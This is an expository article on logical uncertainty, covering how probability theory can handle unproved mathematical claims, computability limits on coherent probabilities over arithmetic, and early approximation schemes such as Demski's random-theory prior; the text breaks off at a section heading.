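# Probabilities for unproved mathematics: how they improve over time and why full self-knowledge stays out of reach

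## Why ordinary probability has no room for unproved mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. The usual example is a remote decimal digit of π. A short program can print the digits of π one after another, and it determines every digit, including the one in place 10^100. No existing computer can run the program that far, so nobody knows what that digit is. Most people asked to bet on it would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post for mathematicians, Yuan (2016) points out that this figure has little justification. The calculation involves no randomness, and when he wrote, nobody had proved that π is normal in base ten, meaning that every string of digits appears as often as expected by chance.

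Probability theory was developed for uncertainty that comes from missing observations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes this from uncertainty that comes from unfinished reasoning, using the example of a computer whose program the observer knows. She may be unsure of the output because the input depended on a coin toss she did not see. Thinking will not help her, so she has to look at the coin, and she can then use Bayes' theorem to revise her beliefs. Or she may know the input too, but not have had time to work out what the program does with it. She can then find the output just by thinking, but the standard theory has no account of what her probabilities should be in the meantime.

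### The difficulty in one step

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1+1=2 implies φ" is also a truth of mathematics, since an implication holds whenever its second half does. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Since 1+1=2 has probability 1, a perfect Bayesian must also give φ probability 1. If φ is false, the same steps applied to "not φ" give φ probability 0, so a perfect Bayesian cannot assign φ a probability of 1/10 in either case.

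The trick does not work on coins, because the law covers only implications that can be proved. "1+1=2 implies that the coin fell heads" may be true, but nobody could prove it from mathematics alone. A theory is a set of axioms. A proof is a finite chain of steps, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule, and the last step is a theorem. The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), which consists of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, plus the principle of induction. PA can express claims about the digits of π, even though π is not a whole number, because they are claims about what a program outputs.

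An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it gives theorems 1, contradictions 0, and adds up over sentences that provably exclude each other. Yuan puts this in three axioms:

- P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a trivially true sentence.
- If A and B are equivalent, P(A) = P(B).
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The law about implication follows from the axioms. Setting both A and B to ⊤ in the third axiom shows that a contradiction has probability 0. If A provably implies B, then "A and not B" is a contradiction, so P(A) = P(A and B). The third axiom also gives P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A), so P(B) is at least P(A). The trouble with π comes from the second axiom. Every theorem is equivalent to ⊤, so every theorem gets probability 1 at once, however long its shortest proof.

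That consequence is called logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A well-known argument against dropping coherence uses Dutch books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines a Dutch book as a combination of wagers that, by deductive logic alone, entails a sure loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to defend the laws of probability, arguing that a person whose degrees of belief break those laws will accept a set of bets that loses money however the world turns out. The natural attitude to π fails this test. Someone who sells, for 10 cents, a ticket worth a dollar if φ is true is certain to lose 90 cents if φ is a theorem. But the buyer can be sure of the profit only after calculating the digit, and the argument ignores how long that takes.

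### Undecided and independent sentences

A sentence is undecided if the reasoner has not yet proved or refuted it, and independent if the theory can neither prove nor refute it. Many writers call both "undecidable", a word that also applies to problems that no program can solve in every case. The distinction matters here because ordinary probability treats the two in opposite ways.

"Undecided" describes a particular reasoner at a particular time and may change with more thought, while "independent" describes a sentence's relation to a theory, which only a change of axioms can alter. The 10^100th digit of π is undecided but not independent of PA, because the calculation would eventually end and its record would amount to a proof in PA. The statement that PA is consistent, meaning that no proof in PA ends in a contradiction, is independent of PA if the theorems of PA are true. A reasoner who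 has found neither a proof nor a refutation of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, does not know whether it is independent of PA.

Coherence leaves plenty of room for doubt about independent sentences. A model of PA is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers form one, and there are others, with extra elements beyond all the ordinary numbers. By a theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, an assignment that gives every theorem of PA probability 1 is coherent exactly when there is a probability distribution over models of PA such that P(A) is the chance that A holds in a randomly drawn one. An independent sentence holds in some models and fails in others, so its probability may be 0.3 or 0.9. On coming to believe that PA is consistent, a coherent reasoner discards the models in which it is not and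 rescales the rest. A digit of π, by contrast, is the same in every model, and there is nothing to spread the probability over. (Whether such a distribution treats "some number has property F" as the limit of its finite cases is a further demand, the Gaifman condition, which the next section takes up.)

The standard theory can therefore represent doubt about questions that proof from the axioms cannot settle, but not about a sum that nobody has done yet.

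### Sentences about themselves

Independent sentences, and many of the limits on what a reasoner can believe about itself, come from diagonal sentences, a device Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931. A diagonal sentence makes a claim about one of its own properties, such as its provability or probability. To construct one, we give every formula of arithmetic a code number, so that formulas about numbers can also be about formulas. Let F be any property of code numbers that the language can express, and let d(n) be the code number of the sentence obtained by replacing the variable in formula number n with the number n. The formula "d(x) has property F" has its own code number, g. Replacing x with g gives a sentence D, which states that d(g) has property F. By the definition of d, d(g) is the code number of D, so PA proves that D is true if and only if D has property F.

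The recipe is not circular, and it works for every expressible F, such as "has no proof in PA" or "receives a probability below 1/2 from a given program". The rest of the subject relies on three theorems, stated here without proof.

In 1936, Barkley Rosser strengthened Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to cover every consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. For any such theory, some sentence about whole numbers is independent, meaning that the theory can neither prove nor disprove it.

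Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic, although there is a formula that does this for the sentences provable in PA.

Martin Löb's 1955 theorem states that if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if PA proves A, then A", then PA also proves A. This means PA can prove that its proofs of a sentence are reliable only if it already proves that sentence. When A is "0=1", the theorem implies that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

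### Good, Savage and Hacking

The statistician I. J. Good saw the problem with π before there was any literature on it. In a short section near the middle of his book, Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, takes the claim that the millionth figure of π is a 7. Since the claim is either provable or disprovable, its probability is 1 or 0. Nobody had done the calculation, and Good thought it natural, at any rate for betting, to say about 1/10. His own theory, "in common with most other theories", forced him to reject that. (Computers passed the millionth figure in 1973, and the question stopped being open without anyone having observed anything except a calculation.)

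Good suggests replacing one axiom, that equivalent propositions have equal probabilities, with the rule that they have equal probabilities if "you" have *seen* that they are equivalent. A theorem then gets probability 1 when you have proved it. Once a set of beliefs leads to a contradiction, it "is now unreasonable", whereas under the old theory it was unreasonable from the start. Good considered the change more than a technicality, observing that applied mathematicians and chess players constantly take a theorem as true because it seems very likely, and that people assume a convergent sequence has nearly reached its limit merely because the last three terms are close together. He thought the rest of his theory could be developed much as before under the new axiom, but he did not do this.

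Savage, who did much to establish the theory of personal probability, pointed out in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) that a person required to risk money on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Suppose the prize for naming the digit correctly is $10. A guess has an expected value of $1 and a calculation secures the whole $10, so calculating is worthwhile if it costs less than $9. This reasoning is sensible, but it gives the guess a 1/10 probability of being right, which coherence rules out. A logically omniscient person has no use for the calculation, so a theory of such people can't be used to work out what the calculation is worth.

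The philosopher Ian Hacking answered the same year in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), which quotes Savage's passage and weakens the laws along the line Good had sketched. Under the weakened laws, a person's probabilities have to respect an implication only once the person knows of it. The philosophers Daniel Garber and Richard Pettigrew later developed similar relaxations.

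Hacking's rules constrain a reasoner's probabilities for a remote digit of π even before anyone has calculated it. Anyone who understands what a digit is has noticed that exactly one of the ten claims "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on is true, so the ten probabilities must add up to 1. A reasoner who gives 50% to each claim breaks the rules. But one who gives 91% to the digit 9 and 1% to each of the others satisfies them, as does one who gives 10% to each. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that we would be suspicious of anyone who was almost sure, for no reason, that a remote digit of π was a 9, but Hacking's rules do not explain this suspicion.

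### Three ways to answer Savage, and their costs

The statisticians and philosophers Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane took up Savage's problem in 2012 and returned to it in a talk, *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019). They restate his challenge as the question of how to represent uncertainty so that one may learn from mere thinking or computing. They discuss two existing strategies and add their own.

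One strategy is to shrink the set of propositions that have probabilities. The usual theory requires this set to be closed under logical operations, so that if it contains A and B, it also contains "A and B" and "not A". Without that requirement, a person can hold an opinion about the digit without holding one about all the propositions that connect it with 1+1=2. But the theory then gives no guidance about the propositions left out, and it does not determine what to believe when further thought adds one of them to the set.

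Another strategy uses Good's character the Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who knows more about the evidence than the statistician and withholds some of it. The Stooge chooses a place in the expansion of π without revealing which. The statistician then has ordinary empirical uncertainty about an unidentified digit, so a probability of 1/10 can be coherent. But the person in Savage's example knows which digit is at stake. Reasoning as though she did not would violate the principle of total evidence, the rule that one should base one's probabilities on everything one knows.

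Seidenfeld and colleagues favour admitting the incoherence and measuring it. They start from de Finetti's betting game, in which a person names a price for a quantity and an opponent decides whether to buy or sell at that price. The only coherent price for a mathematical constant is the constant itself, so a person who has not done the calculation will usually be incoherent. In 1999 the three defined rates of incoherence, which compare the loss an opponent can guarantee with the size of the stakes, and they suggest these rates as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. If the ticket on φ is priced at 10 cents, the sure loss is 90 cents per dollar ticket if the digit is a 7 and 10 cents if it is not.

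This approach is honest, and it allows for degrees: a person can be slightly or badly wrong about arithmetic. But nobody can tell which of the two losses applies without computing the digit, which Savage wanted to avoid. The size of the loss also doesn't by itself justify a probability of 1/10. For the one ticket alone, a price of 50 cents minimizes the worst-case loss.

### The number before the proof

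Mathematicians do assign such probabilities, and not only to digits. Yuan mentions that a reasonable probability that a very large number N is prime, before anyone has checked it for divisors, is about 1 in ln N (the natural logarithm of N), or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. In the discussion below his post, the philosopher David Corfield gives an example in which confidence changes during the work. A student is 50% sure of her formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that for height zero it gives the correct area of a flat ring, a test that a correct formula must pass. If the student had given a 10% probability to the formula being wrong and passing anyway, Bayes' theorem raises her confidence to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

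The student's revision is ordinary probability and is unobjectionable, but her starting probabilities need a separate justification. Good and Hacking can say how her beliefs must fit together once she knows of an implication, but neither has a rule that would give her the 50% or the 10%, or that would have ruled out starting with 2% and 40%. Garrabrant and colleagues criticize all the relaxed conditions on these grounds, because they don't specify which probabilities a reasoner should assign when it suspects a relationship but cannot yet prove it.

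## What no computable probabilities over arithmetic can achieve

Good and Hacking weakened the laws of probability to suit a reasoner who has not finished thinking. Logicians instead asked what probabilities a reasoner would hold after unlimited thought. A limited reasoner could try to approach this ideal over time, but the most attractive version is so complex that no sequence of calculations converges to it. Calculations can converge to more modest versions, but no program can compute them outright.

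### Spreading probability over complete theories

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, credit the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with starting the project of defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. Carnap's language had no quantifiers ("for all" and "there is"), so it could not express a conjecture about every number. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, extended the project to full first-order logic, the logic in which PA is written. In this setting, a coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of a theory.

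A complete, consistent extension of PA is a set of sentences that contains all the theorems of PA, includes either A or "not A" for every sentence A, and never leads to a contradiction. The true sentences of arithmetic form one such set. Another contains the false sentence "PA is inconsistent", which PA cannot refute. The sentences that hold in any given model of PA form such an extension, so the distribution over models from the previous section is also a distribution over extensions.

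The spread of probability can be pictured as a tree that forks over each sentence of arithmetic in turn, in some fixed order. At the first fork, one branch adds the first sentence, A, and the other adds "not A". Each branch then forks over the next sentence, B, and so on. If P(A) is 0.7, 0.7 of the probability goes into the branch for A, and P(A and B) is the part of that 0.7 that continues into the branch for B. Coherence ensures that no probability is lost at a fork and that none enters a branch whose sentences contradict PA. The sentences along an endless path that avoids all such branches form a complete, consistent extension of PA, and P(A) is the total probability of the paths that include A.

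### The Gaifman condition

Coherence does not determine how the probability of a statement about all numbers should relate to the probabilities of its instances. The Gaifman condition requires the probability of "every number has property F" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "every number up to n has property F". Equivalently, the probability of "some number has property F" must be the limit of the probability of "some number up to n has property F".

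The Gaifman condition is appealing because it lets observations raise the probability of an empirical law towards 1. Suppose a reasoner numbers the swans she will observe, gives "every swan is white" a probability of 0.3, and gives "the first n swans are all white" a probability that falls towards 0.5 as n grows. The law implies that the first n swans are white, so after n white swans its probability is 0.3 divided by the probability of that run. This ratio rises towards 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, but no higher. The difference of 0.2 between 0.5 and 0.3 is the probability that swans 0, 1, 2 and so on are all white and yet some swan is not. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability of the run falls towards 0.3 instead, so the law's probability rises towards 1.

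First-order logic permits this odd possibility because some models have extra elements. The exceptional swan can have a "number" beyond all the ordinary ones, and no set of first-order axioms true of the ordinary numbers can exclude such elements. But someone who means the ordinary whole numbers would dismiss this possibility, and for her the Gaifman condition merely expresses what "every number" means.

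Gaifman and Snir used the condition to study learning from experience. Their language adds finitely many empirical symbols to arithmetic, so it can express claims such as "toss number 13 fell heads". The possible worlds differ in how the tosses fall, but the numbers in every world are exactly the ordinary whole numbers. Every truth of arithmetic therefore holds in all the worlds and gets probability 1, even if no one can prove it.

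Gaifman and Snir call a probability function dogmatic to the extent that it gives probability 0 to consistent sentences, because no evidence can raise a probability of 0. For example, a reasoner who treats coin tosses as independent and fair is dogmatic about "every toss falls heads". The probability of n heads in a row is 1/2^n, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the sentence has probability 0 and would still have it after a thousand heads in a row. Gaifman and Snir prove that less dogmatic probabilities have to be more complex.

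As a simple example, suppose a program computes the probability of every finite run of coin tosses. A second program can use it to generate a sequence by choosing, at each toss, the outcome to which the first program gives the lower probability. Each choice cuts the probability of the run to about half or less, so the entire sequence gets probability 0 even though it is computable.

Gaifman and Snir measure complexity only on elementary sentences, which combine particular empirical claims, such as "toss 13 fell heads and toss 14 did not". This is a natural choice, since the values on these sentences determine all the others. But it makes the fair coin count as computable even though its values for arithmetical sentences amount to a complete list of arithmetical truths. That is harmless for studying coins but doesn't help someone who wants a probability for the twin prime conjecture.

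### A prior that can confirm every law

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Ng and colleagues extended this work to higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and properties as well as individuals. They wanted a prior (a set of starting probabilities) that an automated reasoner could update with Bayes' theorem, and they asked which priors can confirm universal laws.

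As in the swan calculation, a law's probability tends to 1 as its instances are confirmed if and only if two conditions hold. The probability that the first n instances hold must fall to the probability of the law itself as n grows, and the law's probability must be above 0. The Gaifman condition guarantees the first. For the second, Hutter and colleagues use a principle of the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot, that an event of probability zero singled out in advance will not happen. This implies that a reasoner should not give probability 0 to anything possible.

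On a strong reading of what counts as possible, every sentence with a model must have positive probability, so nothing is certain without proof. This reading conflicts with the Gaifman condition. Assume that PA is consistent. For each number n, PA can then prove by a finite check that n does not encode a proof of "0=1", so each of these claims has probability 1. By the Gaifman condition, "no number encodes a proof of 0=1" also has probability 1. This sentence states that PA is consistent, which PA does not prove, so it is certain without proof.

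Hutter and colleagues therefore adopt a weaker reading, which protects only sentences that hold in a separating model. In such a model, whenever something has a property, something with a name in the language has it. They prove that a prior can confirm every universal hypothesis with a separating model if and only if it satisfies both the Gaifman condition and this weaker principle. They also prove that such priors exist when the language has countably many symbols. One can build such a prior by listing the sentences that have separating models, choosing such a model for each, and giving the chosen models the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. No program can carry out this construction, because no program can list the sentences that have separating models.

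### Certainty about simple laws spoils harder ones

Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program can even approach this uncomputable ideal. They did so at a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, which published their technical report the following year.

A Π1 sentence has the form "every number n has property F", where a finite calculation can check F for any given n. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every n there is an m such that n and m stand in relation R", where a finite calculation can check R for any given n and m. An example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every n there is a pair of primes greater than n that differ by 2. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), if an agent's confidence in every true Π1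 statement converges to 1 as it sees more examples, then, given some plausible coherence properties, it must assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 statements.

A diagonal sentence like those described in the previous section shows why. Suppose a program produces an endless sequence of guesses at the probability of each sentence. Suppose also that the guesses converge to coherent limits, and that the limit is 1 for every true Π1 sentence. Choose a small number, say 0.01, and let D be the Π2 sentence "for every n, some guess after the nth puts the probability of D below 0.01".

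Suppose D is false. Then from some guess onwards, say the 500th, all guesses for D are at least 0.01, so their limit is at least 0.01. But "every guess for D after the 500th is at least 0.01" is a true Π1 sentence, so its limiting probability is 1. It implies "not D", so by coherence D has limiting probability 0, which contradicts the limit of at least 0.01. D is therefore true, so infinitely many guesses for D are below 0.01, and since the guesses converge, their limit is at most 0.01. The same argument works with one in a million in place of 0.01.

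This conclusion is troubling for anyone who wanted to use probabilities to be roughly right about unproved mathematics. D is contrived, and a reasoner could perhaps tolerate mistakes about sentences like it, but the proof doesn't rule out mistakes about other kinds of sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues cite the result as showing that Hutter and colleagues' proposal has no computable approximation. PA proves every instance of a true Π1 sentence, so each instance has probability 1, and the Gaifman condition then gives the sentence itself probability 1. The argument about D therefore applies to any limit of computable guesses that satisfies the condition.

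### Over arithmetic, the Gaifman condition leaves no doubt at all

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, ask how much of the ideal must be given up. They start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's demands that any inductive logic have a language rich enough for scientific hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic, and that its probabilities be accessible, since he thought of such a logic as the design for a learning machine. Mercier and colleagues treat computability as the best form of access and look for what comes closest to it.

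They prove that if a coherent assignment over PA satisfies the Gaifman condition, then it gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. The proof works upwards from simple sentences:

1. Take "some number has property F", where a finite calculation can check F. If the sentence is true, PA proves it by exhibiting the number, so it has probability 1. If it is false, PA refutes every instance. Each claim "some number up to n has F" then has probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does the whole sentence.
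2. The probability of "not A" is 1 minus that of A, so the negations of these sentences, which are the Π1 sentences, also get the right values.
3. Now take "there is an x such that every y stands in relation R to x". For any particular x, what remains is a Π1 sentence, whose probability already matches its truth value. If the sentence is true, some instance has probability 1, and so does the whole. If it is false, all instances have probability 0, and the Gaifman condition again carries the 0 to the whole.
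4. Repeating the last two steps covers sentences with any number of alternations between "for all" and "there is". Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one of this form.

So the twin prime conjecture, like every other open problem of arithmetic, has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If a formula of arithmetic could define such probabilities, then "the sentence with code number x has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. This result is much stronger than the claim that no program computes the probabilities, because arithmetic can define every computable function, every limit of computable guesses, and many functions beyond those.

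The condition is also hard to drop. Mercier and colleagues show that it follows if every possible world contains only the individuals that the language can name. In such worlds, "some individual has F" holds exactly when F holds of individual 0, or 1, or a later one, so its probability must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that F holds of at least one individual from 0 to n. Gaifman and Snir use such worlds, so they could not have dropped the condition without changing them. Dropping it requires allowing models with extra elements, as Mercier and colleagues do in their own investigation, and in practice this means tying probability 1 to what PA proves instead of what is true of the ordinary numbers.

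As in the swan example, a reasoner whose probabilities violate the condition may give probability 1 to every instance of Goldbach's conjecture but 0.6 to the conjecture itself, and never revise either.

### Coherent probabilities as the limit of guesses

In return, the reasoner gets a target that a program can approach. A function is limit-computable if a program can produce, for each input, an endless sequence of guesses that converges to the correct value. The guesses need not have a computable bound on their error. Provability in PA is a simple example. A program can guess whether a sentence is a theorem by answering "no" while it searches through all proofs, then switching to "yes" if it finds one. The answer changes at most once and is eventually correct, but someone looking at a "no" can't tell whether it is final.

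Mercier and colleagues prove that limit-computable coherent probabilities exist, using a construction due to the logicians Adolf Lindenbaum and Solomon Feferman. It goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless PA, together with the sentences accepted so far, refutes it, in which case it accepts the negation. The result is a complete, consistent extension of PA. No program can always tell when no refutation exists, but for its nth guess it can search the first n proofs. Newly found refutations will sometimes overturn an earlier choice and everything built on it. For the first k sentences, this can happen at most 2^k − 1 times, because there are only 2^k combinations of choices and the program never returns to one it has abandoned. So every choice eventually settles. Giving probability 1 to the accepted sentences and 0 to the rest is coherent because it puts all the probability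 on a single path of the tree.

A reasoner with these probabilities is certain about everything, including independent sentences, so it has nothing left to learn. Mercier and colleagues improve on this by mixing several extensions that start from different assumptions. For instance, a mixture can give weight 1/2 to an extension that assumes PA is consistent and 1/2 to one that assumes PA is inconsistent. The consistency of PA then has probability 1/2, and conditioning on it changes the other probabilities.

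One can take the idea further and avoid all certainty without proof. For each sentence in the list, run the construction with that sentence moved to the front, and give the resulting extensions the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every sentence that PA doesn't refute comes first in one of these runs, is accepted there, and so has a positive probability. Only theorems have probability 1. The mixture is still limit-computable, because the nth guess can use the first n extensions, and the weight of the rest shrinks to nothing. (Demski's method of sampling random sentences, which the next section describes, achieves the same combination.)

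This is close to the approach of Garrabrant and colleagues, who require coherence only of the beliefs that a reasoner approaches in the limit. Mercier and colleagues are dissatisfied with it, mainly because a reasoner learns nothing about its present guesses from a limit without a known rate of convergence. They therefore try to find probabilities that are computable, not just limit-computable.

### Why no program can compute them

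No program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, but this alone doesn't rule out a program that computes coherent probabilities. Coherent probabilities give every theorem probability 1, and they may also give probability 1 to sentences that PA doesn't prove, as the single extension above does. Computing them therefore wouldn't necessarily identify the theorems. Mercier and colleagues instead prove that no program can compute them by following a path through the tree.

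Suppose a program could compute coherent probabilities, meaning that for any sentence and any margin of error it returns a number within that margin of the true probability. We use it to choose one branch at every fork. At the root, before any choices, the probability is 1. Suppose that after some forks we have reached a branch whose probability is at least c, a known positive number. The next sentence, B, splits this probability between "the choices so far and B" and "the choices so far and not B". These add up to at least c, so one of them is at least c/2.

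We ask the program for both values to within c/8 and follow the branch with the larger reported value. Asking only which branch is positive might not work, since a reported value of 0.001 with a margin of 0.01 is compatible with 0. At least one branch has a true value of at least c/2, so the larger reported value is at least c/2 − c/8 = 3c/8, and the true value for that branch is at least 3c/8 − c/8 = c/4. We then repeat the step from that branch. After k forks the probability is at least 1/4^k, which is always positive.

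Let X be the set of all sentences accepted along this path. It has the following properties:

- X is complete, because at every fork we accepted a sentence or its negation.
- X is consistent with PA. A contradiction would be a finite proof and would use only finitely many sentences of X. Coherence would give those sentences together probability 0, but we made sure that every finite stretch of the path has a positive probability.
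- X contains every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and we never accept it.
- X is computable. To find out whether it contains the kth sentence in the list, we run the procedure through k forks and look.

No such set exists. Since X is computable, a program can list its members, which we can treat as the axioms of a theory. The theory is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, so by Rosser's theorem some sentence is independent of it. But for every sentence, X contains either that sentence or its negation, so no sentence is independent of the theory. This contradiction shows that the program we assumed cannot exist.

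Settling for less than full computability, such as a program that produces only lower bounds, does not help. Suppose the program's lower bounds rose towards P(A) for every sentence A. Since P(A) = 1 − P(not A), the lower bounds for "not A" would give upper bounds for A that fell towards P(A). Running the program until the upper and lower bounds were close enough would then compute P(A) to any desired precision.

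A program that returns a probability for each sentence must therefore violate coherence somewhere. The violation can be slight or gross; giving every sentence probability 1/2, for example, is computable but ignores logic altogether. Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground, such as requiring only that a reasoner who has learned both A and that A implies B be certain of B. This is close to Hacking's weakened laws, and it also leaves open what the reasoner should believe before learning these things. The alternative is to let the probabilities change over time, so that they are incoherent on every day but coherent in the limit.

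The table below shows which properties probabilities over the sentences of arithmetic can have at the same time, assuming the axioms of PA are true. "No certainty without proof" means that only theorems have probability 1.

| Properties required together | Possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computable, no certainty without proof | Yes, if incoherent | Give every sentence probability 1/2 |
| Computable, coherent | No | Following a path of positive probability would compute a complete, consistent extension of PA |
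| Limit-computable, coherent | Yes | Put all the probability on one limit-computable extension |
| Limit-computable, coherent, no certainty without proof | Yes | Mix extensions that begin with each sentence in turn |
| Coherent, Gaifman condition | Yes, in exactly one way | Every true sentence has probability 1 and every false one 0 |
| Limit-computable, coherent, Gaifman condition | No | Arithmetic could then define its own truths, against Tarski's theorem |
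| Coherent, Gaifman condition, no certainty without proof | No | The consistency of PA has probability 1, but PA does not prove it |

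## The first methods that approach coherence step by step

No program can compute coherent probabilities, but a program can produce guesses that converge to them. Algorithms designed to do this appeared between 2012 and 2016. The guesses turned out to matter more than the probabilities they converge to, because a reasoner with limited time can use only the guesses.

### Demski's random theories

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes a procedure that builds a theory by endlessly drawing sentences at random. The procedure writes each sentence piece by piece, with a fixed probability for every choice, so short sentences come up more often than long ones. It adds each sentence to the theory if it is consistent with the sentences already there, and otherwise discards it. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory.

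These probabilities are coherent. A theorem cannot contradict a consistent list, so the procedure eventually draws and accepts every theorem. For any other sentence A, the list eventually contains exactly one of A and "not A". In the previous section's tree, the list follows a random path and becomes a complete, consistent theory. If every list starts with the axioms of PA, the resulting theory extends PA.

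No program can carry out this procedure exactly, since no program can always tell whether a list is consistent. Demski therefore replaces the test with a search of limited length. To estimate the probability of A, the program does the following:

1. Start a new list.
2. Draw a sentence, add it, and spend t steps looking for a contradiction. If one turns up, remove the sentence.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list contains A or "not A", and count a "yes" or a "no" accordingly.
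4. Increase t by one and go back to step 1.

The estimate is the share of "yes" results. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so as t grows, the search misses contradictions in fewer and fewer lists. Consistent lists eventually make up almost all of the count, and the estimate converges to the probability of A.

### A small example by hand

Let A be "the program prints 7" and B be "the program prints 8", where both refer to the same program. The only axiom is that A and B are not both true, and every list starts with it. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the procedure draws only from A, B, "not A" and "not B". Negations are longer, so we make them half as likely. A and B each have a 1/3 chance of being drawn, and each negation has a 1/6 chance.

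At first, t is too small for the search to derive a contradiction from A, B and the axiom. The only contradictions it finds are between a sentence and its own negation. A therefore gets on the list if it comes up before "not A", which happens with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3. The same holds for B, independently. The two probabilities add up to 4/3, although the axiom allows at most 1.

Once t is large enough, the search finds the contradiction, so A and B can no longer both join the list. If the first draw is A (probability 1/3), A joins the list. If the first draw is B or "not A", A can no longer join. If it is "not B" (probability 1/6), A can still join, and it is drawn before "not A" with probability 2/3. The probability of A is therefore 1/3 + (1/6 × 2/3) = 4/9, and by symmetry B has the same probability.

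| Sentences on the list in the end | Before the search finds the contradiction | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4/9 | 0 |
| A and "not B" | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| B and "not A" | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| "not A" and "not B" | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Total probability of A | 2/3 | 4/9 |

The running estimate changes more slowly, because the early lists stay in the count. Suppose the search first finds the contradiction on the 101st list. About 67 of the first 100 lists contain A, and about 400 of the next 900 do. After 1,000 lists the estimate is 46.7%, and it is still falling towards 44.4%.

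Demski thought such approximations had some good properties for a reasoner that is not logically omniscient. If a theorem's proof is too long to find in the available time, the approximation assigns the theorem a probability based on how well it fits the evidence, as it does for any unproved sentence. The probability of "every number has property F" then tends to rise as more instances are confirmed, though Demski says that making this precise would require further assumptions. It does not rise to 1, because a list may begin with "some number lacks F", which no number of confirmed instances contradicts. The previous section showed that computable guesses have this limitation.

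### Coherence among the sentences one has in mind

A different approach applies the laws of probability only to relations that the reasoner can notice. Demski describes an earlier proposal by Gaifman, which defines probabilities for a finite set of sentences and requires consistency only along chains of deduction that stay inside the set. Gaifman's example was Marin Mersenne, the seventeenth-century mathematician, who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. The number is not prime, so this belief and his other beliefs about multiplication together implied that 0 = 1. Under Gaifman's rule, Mersenne breaks no law as long as the refutation uses sentences that he has never considered.

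Paul Christiano, then a student at Berkeley, worked on the same difficulty in *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014). According to MIRI's announcement, the report suggests a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updating them on observations. The hard part is to relax the requirement of logical consistency enough that a bounded reasoner can meet it, while still letting it make useful inferences and learn correctly from evidence. Christiano also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains physical observations, so an ordinary observation can be evidence for an abstract mathematical claim.

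Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* describes related work that he, Christiano and others did at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. He imagines a mathematician who keeps only a finite set S of sentences in her head. Her probabilities must satisfy P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) only if all three sentences are in S. Two equivalent sentences must have equal probabilities only if some proof of their equivalence uses only sentences in S. She can then give probability 1/10 to a claim about a remote digit of π, because the sentences recording the calculation are outside S.

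This allows a probability of 1/10 but does not favor it over other values, which was also the problem with Hacking's laws. Christiano suggested choosing the assignment coherent on S that maximizes a quantity resembling entropy (a measure of how evenly probability is spread), with more weight on short sentences. Ten rival claims about a digit would then get 1/10 each, if S contains the fact that they are rivals and nothing that distinguishes them. Hahn lists this among several ideas that were not yet complete proposals.

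The workshop also found a fault in Demski's probabilities, which Christiano noticed first. Take ten logically unrelated sentences and start the list with the axiom that exactly nine of them are true. If a sentence and its negation are equally likely to be drawn, the first of the ten drawn is true with probability 1/2. If it is false, the other nine must be true, which raises the probability of the second to 3/4, the third to 7/8, and so on. The average over all ten positions is 9/10, so a procedure that drew the sentences in a uniformly random order would correctly give each of them probability 9/10. But Demski's procedure tends to draw short sentences early, so their probabilities end up closer to 1/2.

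Hahn's own version has 10^100 sentences, of which exactly 90% are true. The scheme gives a probability of about 0.5 to sentence number 0 and to any other sentence whose number has a short description. That is far below 0.9, but a probability of 0.5 doesn't justify Hahn's statement that the scheme is "extremely confident" that short statements are exceptions to the trend.

### What convergence leaves open

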